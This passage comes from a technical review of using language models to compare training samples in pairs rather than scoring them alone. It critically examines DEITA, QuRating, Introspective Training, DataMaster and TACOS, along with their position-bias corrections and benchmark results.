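where θ measures how readily the rater declares a draw. Given the twelve results above, this model keeps the gap between A and B at 0.69 and explains the six draws with a larger θ. An alternative by Rao and Kupper assumes that the rater declares a draw whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that in both models, draws become more likely as the two scores get closer.

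However, a draw may not mean that two items are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets of chatbot contests, in which 30–40% of contests were draws. Ignoring the draws when updating the chatbots' ratings made predictions of later results 1–3% more accurate. The paper recommends taking into account the question the chatbots were asked. This makes sense because two chatbots of very different ability can both answer an easy question perfectly.

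Developers can also forbid draws. Thurstone's method did so, and judges in the British exam studies were instructed to toss a coin if they couldn't decide. This gives every comparison a winner, but the coin tosses add noise to the pairs that are hardest to separate.

### Same instruction or different instructions

Pollitt's main argument concerns essays on the same task. In a training pool, where the instructions usually differ, the quality of a sample has two parts, so the rater's impression becomes:

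impression = value of the instruction + quality of the response + offset + noise

| Samples compared | Does the value of the instruction cancel? | Does the offset cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Different instructions, same kind | No | Yes, if it is constant within the kind |
| Different kinds | No | No |

When two samples share an instruction, the rater only has to decide which response is better, but when the instructions differ, it must also decide which instruction is worth more. Suppose one sample has a perfect answer to a question about the capital of France, while another has a good answer, with one gap, to a request for a plan to reduce a factory's water use. The first sample has the better response, but a developer may well prefer to train on the second. If the rater is told only to pick the "better" sample, it has to decide how to weigh the quality of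 the response against the value of the instruction, and it may weigh them differently from one pair to the next.

Exam researchers anticipated similar trouble. In *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, Pollitt and Elliott (2003) considered a case in which one of four syllabuses emphasised skills that the others valued less. They thought most judges would probably undervalue essays from that syllabus because they were used to the other three. They also expected comparisons between different subjects to be slower, harder and less consistent. According to Bramley, the method tolerates judges who differ in severity but requires them to share one idea of what makes work good.

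This is the reason for sorting a pool into clusters before comparing samples. If each cluster contains samples of a similar kind, the rater is likely to be about equally harsh on both samples in a pair. The instructions may still differ in value, but that difference is easier to judge between two maths problems than between a maths problem and a recipe.

Clustering helps only to the extent that samples in the same cluster share the same rater offset. A cluster about rivers could contain a poem, a geography lesson and a calculation of water flow, and a rater that scores calculations too harshly would underrate only the third. If topic matters as little for training data as it seemed to in Sunkavalli's essay studies, developers should focus more on grouping samples by task than by topic.

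### How many comparisons are needed?

If each of n samples appears in k comparisons, the total is kn/2 calls to the rater, since each call compares two samples. Showing each pair in both orders, to counter position bias, doubles the number of calls.

| Design | Calls | Pool of 52,000 | With both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sample alone | n | 52,000 | – |
| Every possible pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 1,351,974,000 | 2,703,948,000 |
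| Every pair within clusters of 100 | 99n/2 | 2,574,000 | 5,148,000 |
| 25 comparisons per sample | 25n/2 | 650,000 | 1,300,000 |
| 10 comparisons per sample | 10n/2 | 260,000 | 520,000 |

Pollitt thought that 25 comparisons per exam script would always be enough for simple scoring, and that careful pairing could reduce this to fewer than 20. These figures are a rough guide for language models, which may need more or fewer comparisons.

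The number of calls understates the cost because each call contains two samples. With 10 comparisons per sample, the rater reads every sample ten times, or twenty times if it judges each pair in both orders. For roughly the same money, a developer could rate each sample alone ten or twenty times and average the scores. A fair test should therefore compare pairwise judgments with averaged absolute scores, much as Benton and Gallacher did with examiners.

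Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) save calls in two ways in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment*. They use the probability that the model assigns to each verdict, which is more informative than a plain win or loss. They also correct for position bias without showing every pair twice. The item shown first should win about half the time across many random pairs, so they estimate the bias from the average and adjust for it.

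When ranking many texts, Liusie and colleagues got similar results from as few as 2% of the possible comparisons as from all of them. In a training pool of 52,000 samples, 2% would be 27 million comparisons, or about 1,040 per sample. But Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, note that the number of comparisons needed grows only in proportion to the number of items. The share of possible pairs needed therefore falls as the pool grows, so the 2% figure doesn't apply to a pool this large, where 25 comparisons per sample would cover only 0.05% of the pairs.

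Pairing samples of similar quality also reduces the number of comparisons needed, because a comparison with an obvious winner provides little information. If one sample has probability p of winning, the information in the result is proportional to p(1 − p). Pollitt calculates that a comparison in which one sample has a 90% chance of winning is only 36% as informative as an even one. Whitehouse and Pollitt used this approach to rank 564 geography essays. They began with random pairs, then matched essays with similar records, and later used estimated scores to choose the pairs. They reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, with about 12 comparisons per essay.

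Benton and Gallacher give a reason to distrust such reliability figures. On their 150 English essays, adaptive pairing had a reported reliability of 0.97, against 0.72 for random pairing, but the scores from random pairs predicted students' other results better. Adaptive pairing also needs the results of each round to choose the next round's pairs, so a developer can't send all the comparisons to the rater at once.

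## How have language models been made to rate samples together?

Comparing samples across a whole training pool takes a lot of computation, so existing methods all reduce the work. Some have a large rater compare a limited set of texts, then train a much smaller model to predict scores for the rest. Others compare each sample only a few times, or put ten samples in one prompt so that the rater reads each of them only once.

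An experiment to test whether seeing samples together helps would have to change only whether the rater sees them alone or together, with the same rater, criteria and number of readings, and then train a model on each selection. None of the studies of these methods did all of that, so their results are better evidence of how well each method works as a whole than of whether comparison itself helps.

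### Scoring six versions of one response

DEITA, a data selection method from 2023, is a response to heaping. *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four responses to a request for the title of a book about a political movement. ChatGPT gave each response 4.5 out of 5 when it graded them separately, but gave them 2, 3, 4 and 5 when it saw them together.

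The method works as follows:

1. Draw 2,000 samples at random from Alpaca. These are the seeds.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each seed's response five times in succession, making it more helpful, relevant, deep, creative or detailed. With the original, this makes six versions of the response to one instruction.
3. Have ChatGPT rank and score all six versions in a single prompt.
4. Train LLaMA 7B to predict the score from the instruction and the response.
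5. Use this trained scorer to grade every sample in the pool, and keep the top 6,000.

The rater compares versions only in step 3. In step 5, the scorer rates one sample at a time, so the scores used to select samples are absolute, although the scorer was trained on comparative ones.

All six versions in step 3 answer the same request, so the differences between their scores don't depend on the value of the instruction or the rater's offset. But ChatGPT never compares versions of different seeds, and its standard may change from one prompt to the next.

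In both of the paper's published examples of quality scoring, ChatGPT scored the four versions of a response 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose it gives those same scores to two sets, one whose versions deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 10 and one whose versions deserve 5, 6, 7 and 8. Two responses that each deserve a 5 then get scores of 5 and 2. The offset between deserved and given scores varies from seed to seed, and it is largest for the seeds that were best to begin with.

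The trained scorer can't undo this, because it never learns which seeds were better. It can learn only what tends to separate high-scoring versions from low-scoring ones across all 2,000 seeds. Some of that is probably length and detail, since the rewriting prompts call for more detail. Joint scoring did spread the scores out, but in the paper's other quality example, where the instruction was to write three new lines for a poem, the version with the top score has about nine.

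#### Results on two pools

Liu and colleagues built a stronger pool of about 300,000 samples from the training data of leading open models, and a weaker one of about 100,000 from Alpaca and similar datasets. They trained LLaMA 13B on 6,000 samples from each and measured MT-Bench scores. Grading a whole pool with ChatGPT would have cost too much, so they tested absolute scoring on 50,000 random samples from each pool and ran their own method on subsets of the same size for comparison.

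| Selection method | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Absolute scores, 50,000 samples | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Joint scoring, 50,000 samples | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Joint scoring, whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

With the 50,000-sample limit, joint scoring beat absolute scoring on both pools, by 0.24 and 0.85 points on MT-Bench. However, absolute scoring did worse than random choice, so it was easy to beat. On the stronger pool, joint scoring was only 0.01 points better than random choice. MT-Bench averages 160 grades, so that difference is less than two points in total. The 0.36-point gain over random choice on the weaker pool is more convincing.

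The results for complexity look similar. Liu and colleagues trained a second scorer in the same way, with ChatGPT making the instruction harder at each step instead of improving the response. On 50,000 samples, joint scoring reached 5.73 on the stronger pool and 5.29 on the weaker one, compared with 5.16 and 4.87 for absolute scoring. Both methods did worse than random choice on the stronger pool.

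Much of DEITA's advantage seems to come from how little compute its trained scorer needs. Selecting 6,000 samples from 50,000 keeps 12% of them, while selecting 6,000 from the whole stronger pool keeps 2%. Searching that whole pool raised the score by 0.34 points, more than switching from absolute to joint scoring did. Even so, picking the longest responses from the whole weaker pool did almost as well (5.65).

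The comparison with absolute scoring also changes several things at once. For the absolute scores, ChatGPT was prompted to rate only the accuracy of the response, while the joint scores came from versions rewritten to be more helpful and detailed. Absolute selection used ChatGPT's raw, noisy grades, whereas the trained scorer learned from about 12,000 scored versions, which would average out much of the noise. A fairer test would train LLaMA 7B on ChatGPT's absolute scores for the same 12,000 versions.

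The complete DEITA method ranks samples by quality score multiplied by complexity score, then selects from the top down, skipping any that are too similar to those already selected. A model trained on 6,000 samples selected this way from the stronger pool scored 6.46 on MT-Bench. In a human comparison on 100 prompts against a model trained on random samples, it won 34% of the time, tied 43% and lost 23%. These results are respectable, but we can't tell how much joint scoring contributed to them.

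### Training a scorer on pairs of documents

*QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) used pairwise comparisons to select pretraining text. This differs somewhat from rating instruction data, because pretraining documents have no instructions, but the paper directly tests pairwise judgments against single ratings.

Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo compare excerpts from two documents, A and B, on one of four criteria at a time: educational value, writing style, facts and trivia, or the expertise a reader would need. The model compared 250,000 pairs for each criterion. They presented every pair in both orders to counter position bias and collected several answers for each order. The share of answers that preferred document B is p.

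They then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to give each text a score s, so as to minimise

loss = −p log σ(s_B − s_A) − (1 − p) log σ(s_A − s_B)

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If three-quarters of the answers prefer B, for example, the loss is lowest when B's score is 1.10 higher than A's.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would not work here, because the 250,000 pairs came from 500,000 documents, or about one comparison per document. QuRating instead trains a model to predict the score from the text, so what the model learns from one pair affects its scores for all similar texts, including those that were never compared. On held-out pairs, the model agreed with GPT-3.5's judgments more than 93% of the time.

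#### The ten-document test

Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style themselves. They then had GPT-3.5 either rate each document from 1 to 10 or judge all 45 possible pairs, and measured agreement with their own ranking using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau was 0.79 for pairwise judgments and 0.61 for single ratings. If there were no ties, the rater would have ordered about 40 of the 45 pairs correctly when comparing documents and about 36 when rating them one by one. Pairwise judgments were also steadier across three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 0.06 for single ratings.

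This is the most direct evidence so far that a language model judges better when it compares, but the test was very small. It covered ten documents and one criterion, used the authors' own taste as the standard, and relied on a rater from June 2023 that is now many generations old. The rater also read each document at least nine times in the pairwise condition, once against each of the others, but only once for a single rating, so some of the advantage may come from averaging. Wettig and colleagues warn that the advantage of pairwise judgments will vary between models and prompts.

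The rater is usually right when the differences are large. The researchers also collected documents that were clearly good or clearly bad on each criterion. GPT-3.5's pairwise choices matched theirs in 92% of cases for facts and trivia and in over 97% for the other three criteria.

#### Results after pretraining

The trained scorer rated a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Wettig and colleagues selected 30 billion tokens from it in various ways and trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. Most of their selections used sampling, with each document's chance of selection proportional to

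e^(s/τ)

where τ is a temperature. A temperature near zero amounts to taking the top scorers, and a very high one to choosing at random.

| Selection | Average on ten tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | 44.9 |
| Writing style, top scorers only | 43.4 |
| Writing style, sampled at τ = 2 | 45.0 |
| Educational value, top scorers only | 46.7 |
| Educational value, sampled at τ = 2 | 46.7 |
| Random, with 50% more data | 46.8 |

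Selecting for educational value improved the model almost as much as 50% more training data would have. Selecting for writing style with the same rater and pairwise procedure barely helped, and taking only the best-written documents made the model worse. So the gains depend heavily on which quality the developer asks the rater to judge. The study has no model trained on documents selected by single ratings, so it can't show whether the pairwise procedure contributed to the gains.

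QuRating also gives an example of an offset that comparison did not remove. It drew most of its pairs at random from the whole corpus, so GPT-3.5 often compared documents of different kinds. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to ignore the language of the text, but English Wikipedia articles still tended to score higher than those in other languages. Wettig and colleagues regard this as a bias, although English articles may be better on average. They also noticed that some documents about schools and universities scored highly for educational value without teaching anything.

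### Seven comparisons per sample

In *Introspective X Training*, a May 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Cui, Lu and colleagues used pairwise judgments on actual instruction-tuning data. Their method, Introspective Training, labels each sample's quality from "low" to "high" and trains the model on all the samples. The model learns what responses with each label look like, and at test time the prompt includes a label to elicit that kind of response. In instruction tuning, the label goes into the system message, the text before the user's instruction that specifies how a model should behave.

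Normally, the labels come from absolute scores. The rater, Qwen3-30B-A3B, grades each text from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual content and efficiency, then gives an overall grade from 1 to 5. Cui and colleagues found that in carefully curated instruction-tuning sets these grades bunched together, so they developed a pairwise alternative:

1. Pair up the samples so that each takes part in seven comparisons.
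2. Show each pair to the same rater in a random order, and ask which sample would be more valuable for training. The rater may declare a tie, which counts as half a win for each side.
3. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to the results.
4. Sort the samples by score and cut the ranking at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles to get five labels.

With only seven comparisons each, some samples will win all of them by luck, about one in 128 if the samples are evenly matched and there are no ties. This hardly matters when there are only five labels, because undefeated samples would get the label "high" anyway, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to keep the top 1%.

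Seven comparisons per sample still require a lot of compute. The dataset in the experiment started with 2.2 million samples, all longer than 4,000 tokens. Comparing each sample seven times would take 7.7 million calls to the rater, which is instructed to write several paragraphs of analysis before every verdict.

#### Results and run-to-run variation

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a 7.5-billion-parameter model on this dataset without labels, with labels from absolute scores, and with labels from pairwise judgments.

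| Labels | Maths | Coding | General | All 12 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6 | 37.2 | 31.8 | 43.7 |
| Absolute | 52.9 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 45.4 |
| Pairwise | 52.9 | 38.8 | 34.7 | 46.1 |

Switching from absolute to pairwise labels added 0.7 points, less than adding labels of either kind did. The pairwise version scored higher on seven of the 12 benchmarks and lower on five. Nearly half of the net gain comes from AIME 2024, a maths competition with only 30 problems, where the score rose from 28.4 to 31.8, a difference of about one problem.

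The researchers tried to reduce noise in the evaluation by, for example, averaging 15 attempts at each AIME problem and 20 at each problem in HumanEval, a coding benchmark. This makes a trained model's score more reliable, but it doesn't show how much the score would change if they trained the model again. They don't report this variation, so the 0.7-point difference could be a real improvement or due to chance in a single training run.

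Even if the improvement is real, it may come from better criteria rather than from comparison. The absolute prompt was designed for pretraining documents and includes criteria such as polished prose and the density of facts. The pairwise prompt was written for reasoning data, with instructions to verify the final answer, check the logic, penalise padding and prefer correct solutions to harder problems. These criteria suit worked solutions much better, and a rater might have produced better labels by applying them to one sample at a time.

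The absolute labels had problems with code. In a separate experiment on coding data, models scored 44.8% on HumanEval when the prompt asked for "medium-low" quality and 36.0% when it asked for "high". Cui and colleagues suggest that the general-purpose criteria rewarded conventional, boilerplate code. If so, keeping only the top-rated samples would have discarded more useful ones.

#### Labelling is different from selecting

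Better labels don't necessarily produce a better selection, because the model still trains on the samples with low labels. To test leaving those samples out, Cui and colleagues continued pretraining a model on a maths dataset, keeping only texts with the top label, the top two labels or the top three. All the texts kept their labels, which came from absolute scores.

The model did better on two maths benchmarks as they included more labels. With only the top label, performance began to fall after enough training, which the paper attributes to overfitting on too small a set. A developer with a fixed data budget may not run into this, particularly if they can make only a few passes over the data. But the experiment is a reason not to treat the 46.1 as evidence for selecting samples by pairwise judgments.

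### Ten samples in one prompt

The most recent of these methods, DataMaster, is also the cheapest per sample. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Instruction Data Selection*, published it in August 2026. A developer describes the data they want in ordinary language, and a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sets up four stages of selection:

1. If the pool covers several subjects, group the samples into clusters and keep those that match the request.
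2. Write simple rules to remove unsuitable samples, such as those that are too short or contain a refusal.
3. Score the remaining samples by how much the model to be trained could learn from them. This combines four measures, including how improbable that model finds the response. Keep the highest-scoring samples.
4. Write a set of quality criteria with weights, rate the remaining samples on each criterion, and keep the 10,000 with the highest weighted totals.

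In the last stage, the rater receives the candidates in batches of ten and gives each sample a score from 1 to 5 on every criterion. For a maths request, the criteria might be mathematical relevance (35% of the total), logical rigour (30%), following the instruction (20%) and educational value (15%). The system prompts the rater to compare the samples with one another and use the full scale, so that strong samples stand out from weak ones.

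Ranking a pool of 52,000 samples in batches of ten takes 5,200 calls to the model, and each call replaces up to 45 pairwise comparisons. Zhou and colleagues spent about $4 to $5 per selection task on calls, not counting the computing for the third stage.

However, a sample's score may depend on the other nine in its batch. Samples in a batch share a prompt and a set of criteria, but batches differ in quality. If batches are drawn at random, the standard deviation of their average quality is about a third (1/√10) of the standard deviation between individual samples. A good sample in an unusually strong batch may therefore score lower than an equally good one in a weak batch. DEITA has the same problem with its seeds, but it is milder here because the average quality of ten random samples varies less than the quality of individual seeds.

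The prompt contains conflicting instructions. Defining 5 as excellent and 1 as terrible would give every batch the same standard, but telling the rater to use the whole range would make the scores relative to the batch. The rater can't follow both instructions when all ten samples in a batch are excellent. Each sample also appears in only one batch and in one position, so neither position bias nor the effect of the other samples in the batch averages out.

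Weighted totals reduce ties whether or not the rater compares samples. A single score from 1 to 5 has five possible values, while the four weighted maths criteria allow dozens of different totals. If the final ranking has few ties, rating samples in batches may have contributed little to that result.

#### Results and the missing test

Zhou and colleagues tested DataMaster on all 18 combinations of three models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, and six pools of maths, medical or coding samples. For each combination, they trained the model on 10,000 selected samples.

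| DataMaster compared with | Combinations in which DataMaster scored higher |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 18 of 18 |
| The best of five established selection methods and random choice | 16 of 18 |
| Claude Code, given the same request | 14 of 18 |
| Training on the whole pool | 12 of 18 |

DataMaster's selections beat random ones by 3.5 to 9.9 points. With Qwen2.5-7B and a pool of 94,000 maths samples, for instance, its selection averaged 34.3% on six maths benchmarks, against 27.7% for random samples and 33.1% for the whole pool. Claude Code, an AI agent that had to make its selection in a single pass on a limited budget, scored 31.2%. Claude Code beat DataMaster in some other cases, including one coding pool where it led by 2.6 points.

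Zhou and colleagues tested what the later stages contribute by adding them one at a time for Qwen2.5-7B, using two maths pools and two coding pools. The full system did best in 16 of 18 benchmark results. In the other two, both from the same maths pool, the model did better without the quality stage.

This suggests that rating quality is useful, but the quality stage adds the rater, the custom criteria and the batches all at once. The rater never scores the same samples one at a time using the same criteria, so the study can't show whether batching improved the selection or only made it more efficient. Each result also comes from a single random seed, and Zhou and colleagues didn't measure how much the scores vary between seeds.

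## How does TACOS score samples within clusters, and what did its tests show?

TACOS (Open Tagging and Comparative Scoring) comes closer to the missing experiment than the methods above, because its tests include a version that keeps the clusters and the score range but rates samples one at a time.

He and colleagues argue that a rater shown one sample at a time has nothing to compare it with, so its criteria shift from sample to sample. As a result, they say, good samples can get low scores and the ranking becomes unreliable. They cite no measurement of this shift. They also object to selecting data by simple rules, such as length, because this reduces variety.

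Some earlier evidence suggested that useful samples get low scores. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected the 1,000 Alpaca samples with the longest responses. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rater in AlpaGasus, had given most of them 3.5, below the AlpaGasus threshold of 4.5. Yet a LLaMA2-7B model trained on them beat one trained on the 1,000 samples with the highest scores. People also preferred its answers to those of a model trained on all of Alpaca, by 71% in 425 judgments.

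This doesn't show that the rater's criteria shifted. A rater with steady criteria could consistently undervalue long responses, or a sample's quality might be a poor guide to how much a model learns from it. Showing the rater a second sample wouldn't fix either problem.

### From tags to clusters

TACOS first sorts the pool so that the rater compares related samples:

1. GPT-4o writes tags for each sample that describe what the instruction is about. It can invent any tag it likes, and for Alpaca it produced more than 50,000 different ones, almost as many as there are samples.
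2. A clean-up step removes rare tags, combines tags that are associated with each other, and merges others by rule. Fewer than 6,000 remain.
3. Phrase-BERT, a model that represents phrases as lists of numbers, places tags with similar meanings close together. The k-means algorithm then groups them into clusters.
4. The label of each cluster replaces the original tags. If a sample's tags fall into different clusters, TACOS merges or reassigns them when they often occur together or mean similar things.

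TACOS adapts its tagging prompt and clean-up step from an earlier method, *#InsTag*. #InsTag was already an open-set method and produced about 6,600 tags, though He and colleagues present their open tags as a way to avoid predefined ones. Unlike #InsTag, TACOS uses the tags to decide which samples the rater sees together.

The clusters may not group samples by task, which matters if the rater's offset depends more on the task than on the topic. In the paper's overview diagram, an instruction asking for an opinion essay on artificial intelligence in healthcare and finance is tagged "Medical" and "Literary". "Medical" is a topic, and a cluster built around it could put the essay next to a question about drug doses.

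K-means can also put a tag in the wrong cluster. In *From Tags to Trees*, Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026) cluster tags in a similar way, but they have a language model review each cluster and move misplaced tags. The TACOS paper gives rules for samples with conflicting tags but doesn't describe a review like this.

#### The longest instruction in each group

After clustering, He and colleagues group the labels by related meaning and use the longest instruction in each group to represent it. They write that this compresses the raw data into a representative subset. They don't say how many groups there are, or whether the rater still scores the other samples in a group.

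If the longest instruction only serves as an example of what its group contains, choosing it has no effect on which samples are selected. If it is the only sample kept from its group, TACOS discards most of the pool by length before scoring any samples. TACOS would then also need well over 1,000 groups for the scores to make a real difference to which 1,000 samples it selects.

It isn't clear what "longest instruction" means. The method of Zhao and colleagues always selects samples by response length, but He and colleagues describe it in one place as choosing the longest responses and in another as using instruction length. If TACOS also keeps the samples with the longest responses, it contains a version of the simple rule it is supposed to improve on, and some of its success may come from that rule.

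### Scoring two samples in one prompt

GPT-4 receives two samples from the same cluster, each with its instruction and response. The prompt describes the topics as related, lists the criteria, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scores each sample from 1 to 100 and gives written feedback.

He and colleagues chose the wider range because they thought narrow scales inflated scores. They also say the criteria bring the rater closer to human experts. However, the published template has only placeholders where the criteria should be, and they report no test of the rater's agreement with people.

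In this template, GPT-4 writes the first sample's score and feedback before it scores the second sample. The first score therefore comes before any written analysis, while the second follows a score and a critique of the other sample. To balance this, TACOS swaps the samples and scores them again. If coming first adds b points to a score and coming second removes b points, the bias disappears from the average:

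((deserved score + b) + (deserved score − b)) / 2 = deserved score

Suppose sample A should score 80 and sample B 74, but position bias b adds 4 points to whichever sample comes first and subtracts 4 from the other. With A first, A gets 84 and B gets 70. With B first, B gets 78 and A gets 76, so B wrongly scores higher. Averaging each sample's two scores recovers the correct 80 and 74. This correction works less well if position affects some samples more than others.

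#### How the scores become a ranking

In the last step, TACOS sorts the samples from all clusters into one list and keeps the top 1,000. The paper leaves out three details needed to repeat the work: how TACOS chooses each sample's partner, how many partners each sample has, and how it combines the scores. The front page of He and colleagues' code repository also leaves them out, but refers readers to a separate file about scoring. He and colleagues have not posted a revised version of the paper.

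The overview diagram shows samples with scores such as 97.15 and 94.14. Two whole-number scores can only average to a whole number or a half, so if these are real, either each sample received more than two scores or the rater used decimals. The numbers may also be made up for the diagram.

The number of partners matters because a sample's score may depend on its partner. A sample that deserves 80 might get 88 next to a very poor one and 73 next to an excellent one. Swapping the order doesn't remove this effect, because the partner stays the same. Scoring each sample with several partners would average out some of it, but each extra partner requires more calls to the model. Even with one partner per sample, scoring all of Alpaca in both orders would take about 52,000 calls.

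The way TACOS uses the scores also gives up the main mathematical advantage of comparison. A rater's strictness cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, but TACOS ranks the samples by the scores themselves. Suppose the rater is strict in one call and lenient in the next:

| Call | Sample | Deserved score | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (−5) | A | 80 | 75 |
| Strict (−5) | B | 74 | 69 |
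| Lenient (+5) | C | 76 | 81 |
| Lenient (+5) | D | 70 | 75 |

The rater orders both pairs correctly, but in the combined list C ranks above A, and D ties with A despite being 10 points worse. A Bradley-Terry model would have used only the two results, A beating B and C beating D. It would have needed more comparisons to rank A against C, but a change in strictness wouldn't have made it rank them wrongly. Putting different clusters into one list raises the same problem on a larger scale.

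So TACOS depends on the second sample making the rater's scores more consistent from one call to the next. This is plausible, since a concrete reference sample may be a better guide than whatever standard the rater would otherwise use. It would be easy to test by scoring a few hundred samples several times alone and several times with different partners, then checking which scores varied less. The TACOS experiments didn't include this test. They measure how well the trained models perform, so we don't know whether comparing samples made the scores more consistent, as intended.

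### How the trained models performed

He et al. used TACOS to select 1,000 samples from Alpaca and another 1,000 from Evol-Instruct, a pool of about 70,000 samples with more complex instructions. They trained LLaMA2-7B on both selections, and LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B on the Alpaca one. Each model made 15 passes over the 1,000 samples, compared with three for models trained on a full pool. Training time fell from 323.4 minutes to 28.5, excluding the time to tag and score the pool.

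The TACOS paper compares its method with four alternatives: the full pool, the 1,000 samples with the highest AlpaGasus scores, the 1,000 with the longest responses, and LIMA. LIMA is a set of 1,000 samples, of which researchers selected 750 by hand from community forums and wrote 250 themselves.

#### AlpacaEval 2.0

These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, in per cent, for models trained on Alpaca samples or on LIMA:

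| Training data | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 2.74 | 3.90 | 3.42 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 2.69 | 4.87 | 4.91 |
| LIMA | 2.74 | 5.64 | 6.76 |
| Longest responses | 3.16 | 4.80 | 7.13 |
| TACOS | 6.21 | 7.28 | 10.55 |

TACOS clearly leads on all three models. On LLaMA2-7B, its win rate is almost twice that of selecting the longest responses and more than twice that of AlpaGasus. The win rates are low, though, and the 3-point lead over selecting the longest responses amounts to about 25 of the 805 instructions. On Evol-Instruct, TACOS scored 7.11% with LLaMA2-7B, compared with 4.32% for AlpaGasus-style selection and 4.09% for the longest responses.

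AlpacaEval's evaluator favours long answers, but He and colleagues don't report length-controlled win rates. On LLaMA2-7B, the TACOS model's answers were about twice as long as the AlpaGasus model's, which may explain part of the gap between them. But length can't explain the TACOS model's large lead over the model trained on the longest responses, because that model's answers were 16% longer. Allowing the TACOS model to write longer answers also lowered its win rate, from 6.21% to 5.78%.

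The paper claims first place among models based on LLaMA2-7B for a different version, which scored 9.64%. For this version, a language model rewrote the selected responses to improve them, and training added random noise to the model's input, a technique called NEFTune. Zhao and colleagues had already tried both steps with the longest responses and scored 7.88%, a result missing from the TACOS table. The lead over the longest responses is therefore 1.76 points when both methods use these steps.

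Even that comparison may be unfair, because the two groups may have used different models to rewrite responses. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo. He and colleagues say in their paper that they used GPT-4, but in their code repository they list ChatGPT. If they did use GPT-4, the stronger model, some of the remaining lead comes from better rewriting rather than selection.

#### MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, the differences are smaller:

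| Training data | LLaMA2-7B | LLaMA2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 3.74 | 5.40 | 5.35 |
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 3.63 | 4.70 | 6.06 |
| LIMA | 3.95 | 5.18 | 6.18 |
| Longest responses | 3.96 | 5.32 | 5.80 |
| TACOS | 4.17 | 5.47 | 6.00 |

TACOS comes first on both LLaMA2 models, but on the larger one it leads the full pool by only 0.07, or about 11 points over 160 grades. On Mistral-7B it comes third, behind LIMA and AlpaGasus. He et al. describe the improvements as consistent across models, but on Mistral-7B, AlpaGasus did slightly better using absolute scores from a weaker rater.

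The baseline scores in both tables, including the AlpaGasus results described earlier, are identical to those Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. He and colleagues seem to have copied them instead of retraining and regrading those models. Copying is normal for a leaderboard, but it means GPT-4 may have graded the TACOS models and the baselines at different times, and small differences in training could affect the results.

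Such differences can be large. The original 7-billion-parameter Alpaca scored 4.54 in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but in these tables LLaMA2-7B, a newer base model, scores only 3.74 after training on Alpaca. The 0.80 gap is nearly four times TACOS's lead over training on the longest responses with LLaMA2-7B.

Rewriting the selected responses had an oddly uneven effect. It raised the TACOS score by 1.60 points on LLaMA2-7B (from 4.17 to 5.77), but by only 0.55 on LLaMA2-13B and 0.08 on Mistral-7B. Rewriting the longest responses added 0.22 on LLaMA2-7B. The paper doesn't explain the 1.60-point gain, and it would be worth retraining that model before relying on the figure. On LLaMA2-13B, the rewritten TACOS samples scored slightly lower than the rewritten longest responses (6.02 against 6.09).

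#### Head-to-head tests

GPT-4 also compared the models' answers directly on five sets of test instructions. The table below averages the results over the five sets for LLaMA2-7B trained on 1,000 TACOS samples from Alpaca. The last column uses the winning score from AlpaGasus, where 1 means the models did equally well.

| Opponent's training data | TACOS wins | Ties | TACOS loses | Winning score |
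|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus, top 1,000 | 69.0% | 17.8% | 13.2% | 1.56 |
| All of Alpaca | 67.8% | 17.8% | 14.4% | 1.53 |
| LIMA | 62.4% | 14.0% | 23.6% | 1.39 |
| Longest responses | 54.4% | 21.6% | 24.0% | 1.30 |

TACOS also beat all four opponents on LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B. On Mistral-7B, it won 55.8% of comparisons with LIMA and lost 29.8%, even though LIMA had the higher MT-Bench score.

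The results on Evol-Instruct are much closer. TACOS won 41.0% of the time and lost 36.6%, for a winning score of 1.04, but it is unclear which opponent these numbers belong to. The win, tie and loss rates against the longest responses are identical to those against AlpaGasus-style selection on all five test sets, so one set of results was most likely copied over the other by mistake.

Zhao and colleagues similarly found that selecting the longest responses beat AlpaGasus-style selection by a smaller margin on Evol-Instruct than on Alpaca. They suggest that Evol-Instruct contains better data to begin with, so even a weaker method finds good samples. Evol-Instruct samples also generally got higher scores from the rater that He and colleagues used. Careful rating may therefore help most in pools with many poor samples.

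#### The same model as rater and evaluator

GPT-4 selected the TACOS samples and also judged the trained models, so the results may partly reflect its own preferences. He and colleagues tried to avoid the biases of language-model evaluators by using ROUGE and BLEU, which measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. On MT-Bench questions, the TACOS model had the highest overlap, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.284, against 0.261 for the model trained on the longest responses and 0.186 for AlpaGasus.

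But the reference texts were GPT-4's answers, so a high score shows that a model writes more like GPT-4. That would be expected if GPT-4 had favored training samples resembling its own writing. On ROUGE-2, which counts matching two-word phrases, the lead over the longest responses was only 0.104 to 0.102.

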